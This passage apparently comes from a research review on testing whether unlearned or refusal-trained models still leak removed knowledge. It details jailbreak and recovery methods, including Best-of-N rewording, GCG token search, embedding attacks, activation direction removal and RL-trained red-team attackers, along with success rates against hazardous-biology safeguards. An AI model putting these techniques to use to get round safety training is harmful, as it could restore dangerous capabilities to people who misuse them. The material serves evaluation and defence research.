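2. Sample 20 answers to each forget-set question and five to each retain-set question.
3. Add the forget-set answers that leak to the forget set, and the correct retain-set answers to the retain set.
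4. Unlearn again on the enlarged sets for five passes through the data, then repeat from step 2, for three rounds in total.

The whole process takes about two hours and reduces leak@128 to 0.041, with no loss on the retain set. But the training uses the same questions, sampling method and grader as the test, so it rewards nearly the same thing the test measures. A good score is therefore weak evidence about whether a reworded question, an edit to the activations or a little fine-tuning would bring the answers back.

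The score is also suspiciously far below the control's, although the retain score suggests that the model still works normally. To avoid the right answer so reliably, the model probably has to store some information about which answer that is. An attacker might be able to recover the answer by asking for an author's genre many times and looking for the plausible genre that never comes up.

RULE did much worse on MUSE-News, where the training questions did not overlap with the test questions. Starting from a BLUR-NPO model, it lowered the score at k = 128 from 0.79 to 0.68, while the score at k = 1 rose slightly, from 0.12 to 0.15. The retain score fell from 0.24 to 0.20. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, but this is roughly what would happen if much of RULE's success on TOFU came from training on the test questions.

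### Guarantees for one question at a time

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) argued in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that testers should sample from unlearned models and put confidence bounds on the results. Sampling has since become a routine check, and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes it as a method for recovering forgotten knowledge.

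Scholten and colleagues usually drew 1,024 answers per question and used 99% confidence. When they scored each answer only as leaking or not, they applied the Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact version of the calculation behind the 3/n rule that also works when some answers leak. If none of the 1,024 answers leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate for that question is 0.45%.

For graded scores, such as the share of a secret that an answer reveals, they bound the probability of exceeding any chosen threshold x:

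P(score > x) ≤ (observed share above x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

Here α is 0.01 for 99% confidence. The bound holds for every threshold at once and makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. With 1,024 samples, its margin is 4.7 percentage points, so even a run with no leaks cannot show that large leaks happen less than 4.7% of the time.

Each bound also covers only one question. If a tester calculates 400 bounds at 99% confidence, up to four could be wrong on average. For 99% confidence that all 400 are correct, the bound after a clean run rises from 0.45% to about 1.0% per question.

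Scholten and colleagues tried the first bound on a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. With greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten them, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10%. With 1,024 samples per question, this means the grader found leaks in at least about 8% of the samples for those questions. However, the grader searched for keywords, and without a control model retrained without the books, we can't tell how many of those keywords a model would produce by guessing.

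As a remedy, they also proposed training the model to be more certain of its answers to forget-set questions. The added loss reduces the entropy, or spread, of the token probabilities, so sampled answers vary less. This works if the model becomes certain of a wrong answer, but the loss doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the later TOFU comparison, the resulting method, NPO+ENT, had a slightly higher leak@128 than plain NPO. Scholten and colleagues also set the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence exceeded 90%, but anyone who holds the weights can turn that off.

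### Random rewordings at scale

Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are for fixed inputs. A tester can also randomise the prompt. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, did this with 159 harmful requests on models trained to refuse them. Their algorithm scrambles letters, changes capitals at random and alters some characters, then samples an answer. It repeats this with new changes until an answer is harmful or it has made N attempts. The result of one attempt does not affect how the prompt is changed for the next, so this is random sampling even though its purpose is to attack.

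Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in the original wording. An attack that made random changes to the wording succeeded on 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. It also succeeded on 52% of the requests to a Llama 3 model protected by circuit breaking. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand and counted partial answers as successes if they contained relevant information.

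Most of this came from changing the prompt rather than resending it. After 500 attempts, random rewordings had succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as resending the original request to the same model. But when Hughes and colleagues resampled a prompt that had worked, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, so a tester who tried each rewording once would miss many that can work.

The success rate rises fairly predictably with the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues fitted this curve, where ASR is the attack success rate:

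−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a curve through the results at 100 and 10,000 attempts has b ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in N nearly halves −log(ASR). The curve gives a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. When Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the result after 10,000, their average error on text was 4.4 percentage points. The formula alone can't support their suggestion that the attack may eventually succeed on any request, because it approaches 100% as N grows for any positive b.

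Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to attack. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It assumes that each request has its own level of resistance and that each rewording adds a random barrier. Averaging over requests gives a curve whose exponent slowly increases with N, so the share of requests that still resist eventually falls faster than a fixed power law predicts. Biroli fitted five parameters to experiments with 100 rewordings per request and used them to predict the results for 10,000. Most of these experiments added Gaussian noise to the model's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token. All the models had three to nine billion parameters.

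All of these models still had the knowledge and were only trained to refuse, so the success rates don't carry over to unlearned models. The warning about using too few attempts still applies, though. A single attempt per request would have made Claude 3.5 Sonnet look almost perfectly safe, and even 100 attempts succeeded on only about half of the requests that 10,000 did.

### Image generators and their seeds

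A diffusion image generator gradually turns random noise into a picture that fits the prompt. The random seed determines the noise, so one prompt can produce many different pictures. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had been trained by other methods not to produce nudity. They ran each of 200 prompts with one fixed seed and then with 20 random seeds. They also ran two published attacks on the same models. Ring-A-Bell writes prompts without access to the model's internals, and UnlearnDiffAtk has full access.

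| Unlearning method | Failures, 1 seed | Failures, 20 seeds | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 45.7% | 76.4% |
| RECELER | 19.5% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 19.1% |
| EAP | 32.5% | 28.6% | 53.1% | 21.7% |

The share of images that failed was about the same with one seed as with 20, as expected if the fixed seeds were typical. But prompts that had passed with one seed could still fail with others. For ESD, 7% of new images from those prompts contained nudity. If that risk were the same for each of these prompts, about three quarters of them would fail at least once in 20 tries.

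For ACE, both optimised attacks succeeded less often than ordinary prompts with random seeds. The attacks change the prompts, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but a tester who ran only the attacks would have concluded that ACE was nearly perfect. For ESD, the attacks succeeded more often, and the random test greatly understated the danger. It therefore makes sense to run both kinds of test and report the higher rate.

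The measured rates again depended heavily on the grader. Five people who looked at 2,000 images per method found nudity in 24.6% of ACE's images and 24.0% of ESD's, roughly twice the automatic classifier's rates. They saw images from only 100 prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

Komaei Koma and colleagues propose a remedy that, like RULE, trains against the sampling test. At each step, they generate images from 20 random noise patterns and update the model on the four in which a classifier detects the most nudity. They counted failures with a different classifier from the one used in training. Over 20 seeds, ACE's failures fell from 491 to 60 of 4,000 images, and ESD's from 510 to 201. The attacks also became less effective, with UnlearnDiffAtk's success on ESD falling from 76.4% to 23.3%. Training against random samples can therefore help against other tests, although Komaei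 Koma and colleagues do not claim to have certified the worst case.

### Choosing what to test

Testers also sample when they choose which data a model should forget. Many experiments with image classifiers pick the forget set at random. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, found that results varied considerably from one random set to another, and that random sets missed the hardest cases. They therefore search for the forget set that an unlearning method handles worst. The search has two levels:

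- The inner level unlearns a candidate forget set and produces an unlearned model.
- The outer level changes the candidate set so that the unlearned model still predicts its labels as well as possible.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the sets found this way gave lower forgetting scores than random sets of the same size. This happened even with a model retrained from scratch without the chosen images, so some of them must be easy to classify from the remaining data. A low score can therefore mean that a set is easy to guess rather than hard to forget, as the control also showed on TOFU.

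Goel and colleagues avoid this by using false labels. They swap the labels of images from two classes, train a model on them, and then apply an unlearning method to remove the influence of the mislabelled images. They count how often the model still confuses the two classes. A model retrained without those images never sees the swapped labels, so if the unlearned model confuses the classes more often than the retrained one, that is good evidence that the images still influence it. This test showed that unlearning only the last layer of a network removes a small fraction of the information. The tester has to plant the false labels before training, so the test can assess an unlearning method but not a finished model.

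A tester can vary the form of each question put to a finished language model. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) scores forgetting by the worst result over direct, indirect and reversed questions. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) reorders the options in multiple-choice questions about images. In one experiment, the original model and the control had both trained on several orders of each question, but the unlearning used only one. Of the questions that unlearned models got wrong in that order, they got 25% right in all the other orders tested, compared with 6% for the control. Testing a few deliberately chosen variants therefore revealed knowledge that repeating the original question with greedy decoding would have missed.

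## Gradient-based search over prompts and activations

A tester who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would make the target answer more likely and try those first, instead of rewording prompts at random.

### How Greedy Coordinate Gradient works

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, adds a string of tokens to a prompt and improves it one token at a time. Andy Zou and colleagues published it in 2023 as a way to make models comply with requests that they normally refuse. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it as a greedy search in which the gradient suggests token swaps and the algorithm applies the best of those it tests. With typical settings, it works as follows:

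1. Choose a loss. The usual one falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, such as "Sure, here is".
2. Add an arbitrary string of tokens to the prompt.
3. Run the model and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of each token in the string.
4. Use the gradient to estimate how every possible swap would change the loss, and list the 256 best tokens for each position.
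5. Draw 512 swaps at random from these lists, run the model on each resulting prompt and measure the true loss.
6. Keep the best swap and return to step 3, for 250 to 500 rounds.

The estimate in step 4 is linear. If g is the gradient at one position, then:

estimated change in loss = g·(e_new − e_old)

Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the current token and its replacement. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. One gradient calculation ranks all of them, and the algorithm then tests fewer than one in a thousand of them.

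The search has to test candidate token swaps because the gradient gives a reliable estimate only for small changes. Text is discrete, so even a single swap can be too large a change, and the estimate may be badly wrong. The search can also get stuck when no single swap helps, even if changing two tokens together would.

### Searching outside real text

The search becomes much easier if the tester stops insisting on real tokens. An embedding attack adds vectors to the prompt and adjusts their numbers directly. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used this update, where e is the added vectors and α a small step size:

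e ← e − α · sign(gradient of the loss)

Each step changes every number in every added vector at once. On four open models trained to refuse harmful requests, the search took an average of nine steps to make the model start its reply by agreeing. Schwinn and colleagues report that this is about 10,000 times faster than comparable searches over tokens.

The resulting vectors usually match no token, so an attacker can't type them into a chat window and needs a copy of the model to use them. An activation attack goes further by changing the model's internal activations, and it may leave the prompt unchanged.

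Success with embeddings therefore doesn't show that any real prompt would work. A thorough embedding search that failed would be stronger evidence that the capability is gone than a failed token search, because the embedding space includes every real string of the same length. But freely chosen vectors can also carry information into the model, and *SoK* (2025) warns that this can produce false positives.

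### Attacks that failed until someone adapted them

When Li and colleagues ran GCG on a model unlearned with an early version of RMU, they got only gibberish. Łucki and colleagues showed that such a failure can come from the attack. They tested three versions of Zephyr-7B: a public RMU model, one they trained with NPO plus a retain-set loss, and one they trained only to refuse hazardous questions. They trained the last with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Refusal training isn't meant to remove knowledge, so the DPO model shows how a merely suppressed capability responds to the same attacks.

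The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio. The other scores were:

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading the answer from the best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Enhanced GCG | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing a direction at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

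RMU trains the lower layers to produce a fixed noise vector when they detect hazardous content, and the noise affects every later token. Ordinary GCG puts its string after the question, when the noise has already started. In enhanced GCG, Łucki and colleagues put the string before the question to keep the model from detecting the topic.

They also changed the loss. Besides rewarding the first ten tokens of the original model's answer, the new loss measured how far the unlearned model's activations were from the original model's on the same text. For RMU, they compared activations at layers 5, 6 and 7, which unlearning had altered, and gave earlier tokens more weight. The string had at least 100 tokens, and they optimised it on easier prompts before harder ones.

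They used only six questions to find the prefix for the RMU model, then added it to every question in the benchmark. The prefix restored 70% of the accuracy that unlearning had removed, although Feng and colleagues object that a prefix this long may itself contain answers. Some prefixes also made the model converse normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes with the best multiple-choice scores did not always restore normal conversation, so the 53.9% score is weak evidence of how well the model could explain the material.

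The result also depended on small details of the prompt. One string scored 51.4% when the question had the usual chat formatting and 31.2% when it didn't. A tester who tried the string only without that formatting could have missed most of the recovery.

Łucki and colleagues also compared blind and guided insertion of characters into the questions. Inserting characters at regular intervals, regardless of the words, barely changed the RMU model's score. For guided insertion, they measured how closely each token's activation matched the direction associated with unlearning. Their algorithm broke up the first token above a threshold, measured again, and repeated this until no token exceeded the threshold.

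On questions altered in this way, the RMU model scored within 2.2 percentage points of the original model. A user could type these questions, but finding where to make the changes required access to the model's internals.

**Removing a direction.** This is the attack that restored Zephyr's score without changing its weights. If r is the average difference between the unlearned and original models' activations at a layer, scaled to length 1, each activation a becomes:

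a − (a·r)r

This works especially well on RMU because the training pushes activations towards one fixed vector, so most of the change lies along one direction. Removing the directions at layers 5, 6 and 7 recovered all the lost accuracy, and removing the direction at layer 7 alone brought the score to 56.7%. An earlier attack by other researchers used the same direction at every layer and reached 54.2%.

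An attacker who downloads only the unlearned model could also carry out this attack. Łucki and colleagues also estimated the direction by comparing the RMU model's activations on hazardous questions with those on general-knowledge questions. Using this estimate in the attack raised the model's score to 54.6%.

NPO and DPO were harder to undo by this method. Removing the direction at any single layer raised their scores to at most about 38%. Removing it at every layer raised them further, but lowered the NPO model's score on a general-knowledge test from 52.1% to 45.6%.

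The retain-set examples covered general biology and did not overlap with the hazardous material. Brief fine-tuning on ten of them recovered two thirds of the NPO model's lost accuracy and over 90% of the RMU model's, and lowered general knowledge by less than two points. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully. A model is unlikely to learn so much hazardous biology from these texts, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

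The full recovery suggests that the other attacks had found less of the knowledge that remained in the NPO model. NPO had looked the most resistant in nearly every other test, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs that it might remove knowledge more deeply. A tester who had run only enhanced GCG would have put the NPO model's capability at 46%.

### Recovering Harry Potter

Schwinn and colleagues tried embedding attacks on the Harry Potter model that Scholten and colleagues later sampled. They wrote 55 questions with short answers. The original Llama 2 answered 34.5% of them correctly, and the unlearned model answered two (3.6%).

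The attack searched for vectors that made the model begin its response with an agreeable phrase, which did not contain the answer. Schwinn and colleagues counted a question as recovered if the right answer appeared in any of the outputs collected during the attack. They also read answers from the model's intermediate layers, in case the last layers suppressed them.

| Method | Questions recovered |
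|---|---|
| One attempt, no attack | 3.6% |
| 100 random samples per question | 27.8% |
| Best embedding attack | 30.9% |
| Embedding attack and sampling together | 38.2% |

Random sampling did almost as well as the embedding attack on this model. The two together recovered more answers than either alone, so each must have found some that the other missed. Schwinn and colleagues had tuned the sampling somewhat, though, by searching for the temperature that worked best and restricting each choice to the ten most likely tokens.

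The combined figure is higher than the original model's 34.5%, but this doesn't mean the attack recovered everything. The original model had only one attempt at each question, and it would probably have scored much higher with a hundred. Some of the recovered answers may also have been guesses.

The attack recovered fewer answers when it was less restricted. With separate vectors for each question, it recovered 25.5% of the answers using one added vector and 20% using twenty. With a single set of vectors shared by all the questions, it recovered 30.9%. Schwinn and colleagues think the less restricted attacks fitted the agreeable opening too closely, without making the rest of the answer more accurate. Shared vectors optimised on a quarter of the questions still recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest.

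They also attacked models trained to forget two of TOFU's invented authors, scoring each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. For a model unlearned by gradient ascent, the score rose from 0.28 to between 0.49 and 0.53. The rise could reflect better fluency as well as recovered facts, since a wrong answer in good English can share many words with the right one.

### Newer unlearning methods

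Several newer methods do better against enhanced GCG. *FALCON* (2025) presents an unlearning method that resisted both enhanced GCG and attempts to read answers from intermediate layers, and cites these results as evidence of more permanent removal. But another method passed nearly the same tests while leaving almost all the knowledge in place.

That method is Representational Addition (RAd), from *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). It trains a model to add a chosen vector to its activations on forget-set text and to leave other activations unchanged. The vector can be random or represent a concept such as truthfulness or refusal. Dang and colleagues designed RAd to study the side effects of unlearning and do not present it as robust.

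One study repeated the attacks of Łucki and colleagues on versions of Zephyr-7B treated with the unlearning method RAd. Before unlearning, the model scored 63.9% on WMDP-Bio in the study's tests.

| Vector added | No attack | Enhanced GCG | Fine-tuning on 5 examples | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8% | 30.1% | 59.0% | 62.8% |
| Truthfulness | 29.7% | 33.1% | 25.3% | 62.8% |
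| Positive sentiment | 26.5% | 26.3% | 29.1% | 63.8% |
| Refusal | 26.2% | 41.4% | 44.8% | 62.5% |

For the random vector, enhanced GCG recovered less than a tenth of the lost accuracy, while direction removal recovered 97%. Dang and colleagues suggest that GCG did badly because the altered activations gave it uninformative gradients. If so, RAd accidentally produces the kind of misleading gradients that Athalye and colleagues found in defences for image classifiers.

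The prefix's effect also depended on the topic of the questions used to optimise it. For the refusal vector, a prefix optimised on biology questions raised the biology score to 41.4%, but one optimised on cybersecurity questions left it at 25.8%. Direction removal was less sensitive to topic. Directions estimated from cybersecurity text restored the biology score to at least 62% for all four models.

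Direction removal is not always the best attack either. Dang and colleagues also trained models to remove a concept's component from their activations rather than add a vector to them. The model trained this way on truthfulness scored 39.8% before any attack, 54.4% after direction removal and 63.8% after fine-tuning on five examples. A tester therefore needs several kinds of attack, such as the eleven that Che and colleagues ran.

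In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) used five unlearning methods to remove knowledge of Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare from three models, then ran GCG and three other tests on the models. GCG recovered nothing from Llama 3 8B under any of the five methods. Peleg and colleagues attribute this to differences in how vulnerable model families are to gradient attacks. GCG's failure would be stronger evidence of removal if the same attack, with the same settings, succeeded on the original Llama 3.

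Another test, activation steering, takes the difference between a model's activations on a question that names the concept and on the same question with the name replaced. It then adds this difference to the unlearned model's activations as that model answers. Only unlearning by gradient ascent consistently brought the attack's results close to chance on all three models.

Peleg and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which models would resist attack without running the attacks. They measured how much these differences scattered from one question to the next, on the theory that a known concept gives them a consistent direction. By one measure, models with more scatter were harder to attack by prompting with related context, but by other measures, models with more varied activations were easier to attack with GCG or steering. The correlations had magnitudes of around 0.5, so none of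 these measures could replace the attacks.

A model that resists gradient-based search may still be vulnerable to other kinds of search. *REBEL* (2026) reports that an evolutionary search over prompts recovered knowledge that several widely used unlearning methods were meant to remove. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* covers methods published up to mid-2026 and finds none that reliably makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

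### Optimisation and sampling at equal compute

Search takes computation that a tester could use for more samples instead. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) looked for the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They tested five attacks, only two of which use gradients, on four open models trained to refuse harmful requests. They used 100 requests and an automatic judge, and measured computation by the number of arithmetic operations.

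| Attack | How it changes the prompt | Cost of one step, in sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Another model rewrites it | 35 |
| BEAST | Adds likely tokens without using gradients | 45 |
| GCG | Swaps tokens using gradients | 92 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves handwritten prompts | 322 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | GCG with a loss based on judged answers | 392 |

A typical attack runs all its steps and then samples one answer. For GCG, 250 steps use as much compute as generating about 23,000 answers of 256 tokens each, so running two fewer steps frees enough compute for 184 answers. Beyer and colleagues found that the most compute-efficient way to match the harm from a typical attack was to run far fewer steps and sample 100 to 200 answers. Adding samples raised the attack success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same total compute, and reduced the compute needed to reach the same success rate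 by up to a factor of 100.

They also compared prompts from later steps with the first prompt, taking the same number of samples from each. Only GCG consistently produced better prompts, though PAIR improved them somewhat. The other attacks improved them only on certain models, or hardly at all. Much of their apparent progress may therefore come from more chances to get a harmful answer.

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. In a GCG comparison with one sample, Gemma 3 1B gave harmful answers to 25% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B to 32%. With 50 samples, the figures were 73% for Gemma and 65% for Llama.

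Optimising the prompt still helps when a model is sampled many times. Without any optimisation, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 46% of requests within 50 samples and 65% within 1,000. After 250 steps of GCG, the 50-sample figure rose to 79% with the usual loss, which rewards an agreeable opening, and to 84% with a new loss that makes the first token of the answer as unpredictable as possible. The 1,000-sample result also varied with temperature, and separate runs gave 61% at 0.7 and 71% at 1.0.

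These figures compare equal numbers of samples, but the optimised prompt took about 23 times as much compute as the 1,000 plain samples. If the two plain-sampling results follow the curve that Hughes and colleagues fitted to random rewordings, 23,000 samples would reach about 79%. This is a rough guess from two points, but it suggests that most of the advantage could disappear at equal compute.

A short search looks more efficient. After five steps with the new loss, 50 samples produced harmful answers to 64% of requests. The search and sampling together were equivalent to about 510 samples, roughly half the 1,000 plain samples that reached 65%.

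Optimisation matters more when a model almost never complies by default. One Llama 2 model had extra training to return to refusing even after a partly agreeable opening. With 1,000 plain samples, it gave harmful answers to only 9% of requests, and extrapolating as before gives about 20% for 23,000 samples. With GCG's optimised prompts, 50 samples reached 52% or 55%, depending on the loss. But on a Llama 3 model protected by circuit breaking, 250 steps of GCG and 50 samples reached 11% at most, about the same as 1,000 plain samples.

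The automatic judge made many mistakes. Two people checked 400 answers it had flagged as harmful and agreed with it on 59% of those from typical attacks. They also checked cases where only one of many sampled answers had been flagged, and agreed on 54%. Beyer and colleagues adjusted their results for these errors and still found a large benefit from sampling. But if the adjustment treats the errors as independent, it will be too small for requests that repeatedly mislead the judge.

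### Why refusal and missing knowledge may behave differently

A model trained to refuse usually still has the knowledge to answer. Its first few tokens often determine whether it will refuse, so each new sample gives it another chance to start differently. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG worked mainly by making refusals less common. Among answers that weren't refusals, the harmful share stayed almost constant on three of the four models.

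If the knowledge is gone, a model that begins its answer agreeably can still only guess, however many samples the tester takes. GCG's usual loss could keep improving anyway, because it depends on the opening and not on the facts that follow. Schwinn and colleagues used the same kind of loss and acknowledge that they did not check whether it made their models invent more answers.

Whether sampling can recover suppressed knowledge depends on where the suppression acts. The Harry Potter model still gave many right answers some probability, so sampling it a hundred times worked nearly as well as attacking its embeddings. RMU and RAd disrupt the activations in early layers, before the model has worked out an answer. Sampling only draws from the output probabilities, so it may find very little even when all the knowledge is still there.

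The equal-compute results therefore don't show how to divide compute when testing an unlearned model. For a model like the RAd versions of Zephyr, a tester could use thousands of samples or GCG steps and the model could still score close to chance, while removing one direction per layer would restore almost the full score.

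## Red-teamers that learn, and human ones

Gradient-based search needs a model's weights, although the strings it finds on one model sometimes work on others. A red-teamer without the weights can learn from past failures which inputs are worth trying. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) made an early direct comparison between a learned predictor of failures and random testing, using agents trained with reinforcement learning. Some agents drove a simulated car and failed if they hit a wall. Others controlled a simulated human body that had to stay on its feet.

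Each trial starts from a situation x, such as the shape of the track. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate f(x), the chance that the agent fails from x. Running this network costs far less than running a trial, so the search can screen many situations first:

1. Draw a batch of situations from the ordinary distribution.
2. Run the agent on the one with the highest f(x).
3. Repeat with a new batch until the agent fails.

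A good agent provides almost no failures to learn from. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 trials, after fewer than 300,000 trials of training. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on records from earlier in each agent's training, when it was weaker and fell more often. This works if the same situations are difficult for the weak and strong versions.

| Task | Random trials to find a failure | Trials with the learned predictor | Speed-up |
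|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

These figures are medians over five agents for each task. A random tester would need about 330,000 trials, more than the training itself took, for a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall at least once. The learned search was 61 times faster on the humanoid and 27 times faster on driving, including the time to train the predictor.

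Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the situations that had caused failures during training. This usually beat random testing on the humanoid, but for one of the five agents, none of the old situations caused a failure. The agent had apparently learned to handle those situations but still failed in others. A fixed list of known attack prompts could mislead someone testing a language model in the same way.

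Finding one failure is easier than finding out how common failures are. To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, choosing situations in proportion to D(x)√f(x), where D is the ordinary distribution and f is the predicted chance of failure. Because of the square root, a situation that looks 100 times as likely to fail is tested only ten times as often, so some trials go to situations with a low predicted chance of failure. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, they needed 750 trials instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an accurate rate requires covering all the common kinds of failure.

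A tester of an unlearned model could try the same approach with copies saved partway through unlearning, which presumably leak more often. But it would miss any kind of leak that appears only in the finished model.

### How language-model red-teamers learn

A language model can write attack prompts against another model and improve them with feedback. In PAIR, one of the attacks Beyer and colleagues tested, a judge model scores each of the target's answers. The attacker reads the earlier prompts and scores, then writes a new prompt. Its weights don't change, so it carries nothing over to the next question. A run tends to explore variations on whatever scored well early, so several separate runs may try a wider range of prompts than one long run.

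Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights as well. The attacker samples a group of prompts, each prompt gets a reward based on the target's answer, and training makes the prompts with above-average rewards more likely. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker this way while also showing it its earlier scores.

The attacker's coverage can shrink as it improves. Suppose one trick works 60% of the time and another works 50% of the time. An attacker that earns a reward only for success does best by always using the first trick, so the tester may never learn about the second. A diversity bonus changes the reward:

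reward = success + λ × novelty

Novelty measures how much a prompt differs from earlier ones, and λ sets its weight in the reward. With λ = 0.2, a fresh attempt at the second trick earns 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 on average, while a repeat of the first, with a novelty of zero, earns 0.6, so the attacker has a reason to switch. How much this improves coverage depends on how novelty is measured. If the measure only compares words, the attacker can earn the bonus by rewording the same trick.

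An attacker trained by reinforcement learning also can't learn from success if the unlearned model never leaks during training. Every prompt then earns zero for success, and a diversity bonus only makes the attacker vary its prompts without direction. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by using weaker agents. For language models, the usual solution is to give partial credit, such as a judge's score for how close a response came to succeeding.

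### The REBEL search

*REBEL*, which Patryk Rybak and colleagues published in February 2026, uses partial credit to breed prompts. The attacker and the judge are both copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters. For each forget-set question, the search works as follows:

1. Ask the unlearned model the original question, and stop if it leaks the answer.
2. Have the attacker write 1,500 variants of the question.
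3. Put each variant to the unlearned model. The judge compares the response with the hidden answer, gives it a score from 0 to 1 and decides whether it counts as a leak.
4. Stop at the first leak. Otherwise, keep the 20 variants with the highest scores and have the attacker write 80 new versions of each.
5. Repeat for up to three more rounds, with 50 versions of each of the best 12 prompts, then 40 of each of the best eight, and finally 40 of each of the best five.

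This adds up to 1,500 + 1,600 + 600 + 320 + 200 = 4,220 prompts per question. The attacker's instructions depend on a prompt's score. If the score is below about 0.3, the attacker must try a different approach. For middling scores, it keeps the main idea and rephrases it, and above 0.8 it only polishes the wording. The first instruction works somewhat like a diversity bonus, because it pushes the attacker away from ideas that have failed.

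Rybak and colleagues tested the search on 400 TOFU questions, using versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. SimNPO is a simpler form of NPO that doesn't need a copy of the original model. AltPO rewards plausible alternative answers, while IdkDPO and IdkNLL train the model to say it doesn't know.

| Unlearning method | Direct question | 1,000 samples | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.00% | 45.25% | 60.00% |
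| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| AltPO | 1.50% | 13.25% | 30.00% |
| IdkDPO | 0.00% | 4.75% | 22.00% |
| IdkNLL | 0.50% | 3.25% | 22.00% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.50% |
| GradDiff | 0.00% | 1.75% | 8.25% |

For RMU, the search recovered 66 answers and sampling recovered 7. For SimNPO, sampling found 181 of the 240 answers the search found. The difference probably depends on where each method suppresses the answer. SimNPO seems to leave some probability on the right answer, so sampling eventually produces it. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" may do so almost every time it sees the original question, but not when it sees an unusual version of it.

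### Is the comparison fair?

REBEL could use 4,220 prompts per question, but the sampling test used only 1,000 answers. Between 10 and 1,000 samples, SimNPO's leak rate rose by about four points with each doubling. If that continued, 4,220 samples would reach about 54%, closing more than half of the gap with REBEL. The same calculation gives only about 6% for IdkDPO and 2% for RMU, so the number of attempts doesn't explain most of REBEL's advantage for those two methods. Counting attempts also understates the compute REBEL uses, because a seven-billion-parameter attacker writes every prompt for a one-billion-parameter target.

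The search also differs from sampling in both varying the wording and using feedback. Rybak and colleagues compared three schedules on a SimNPO model and 200 questions. A schedule with few rounds and many variants recovered 47.5% of the answers, and one with many rounds and few variants recovered 51.0%. Most of the successes came in the first rounds, before feedback could have had much effect. Much of the gain over sampling may therefore come simply from asking in many ways, as it did when Hughes and colleagues reworded harmful requests at random. A run of 4,220 rewordings without selection would settle this, but *REBEL* does not include one.

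A more serious problem is that the attacker sees the hidden answer. It is told not to put the answer in the prompt, but sometimes does anyway. In one published example, the original question asked where an invented author grew up and how that might have influenced her writing. The attacker's prompts named the city and mentioned geology, another part of the hidden answer, and the judge then counted the response as a leak. The unlearned model had given the right city when asked directly, but the judge had missed it.

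Hints can be harder to spot. Another question asked about an author's genre, and the answer was *Star Wars*. The successful prompt asked which "universe" the author wrote about. An ordinary user who had forgotten the answer could not have written that hint on purpose.

Rybak and colleagues also ran the search on 100 questions from WMDP-Bio, where an attack succeeds if the right letter becomes the most probable of the four. Success rates ranged from 31% for GradDiff and 33% for SimNPO to 93% for IdkNLL. These rates are hard to interpret because the search stops at the first success, so lucky guesses add up as they do in repeated sampling. GradDiff's 31% after thousands of attempts suggests that the model gave nearly the same letter whatever the prompt, which is not good evidence of removal either.

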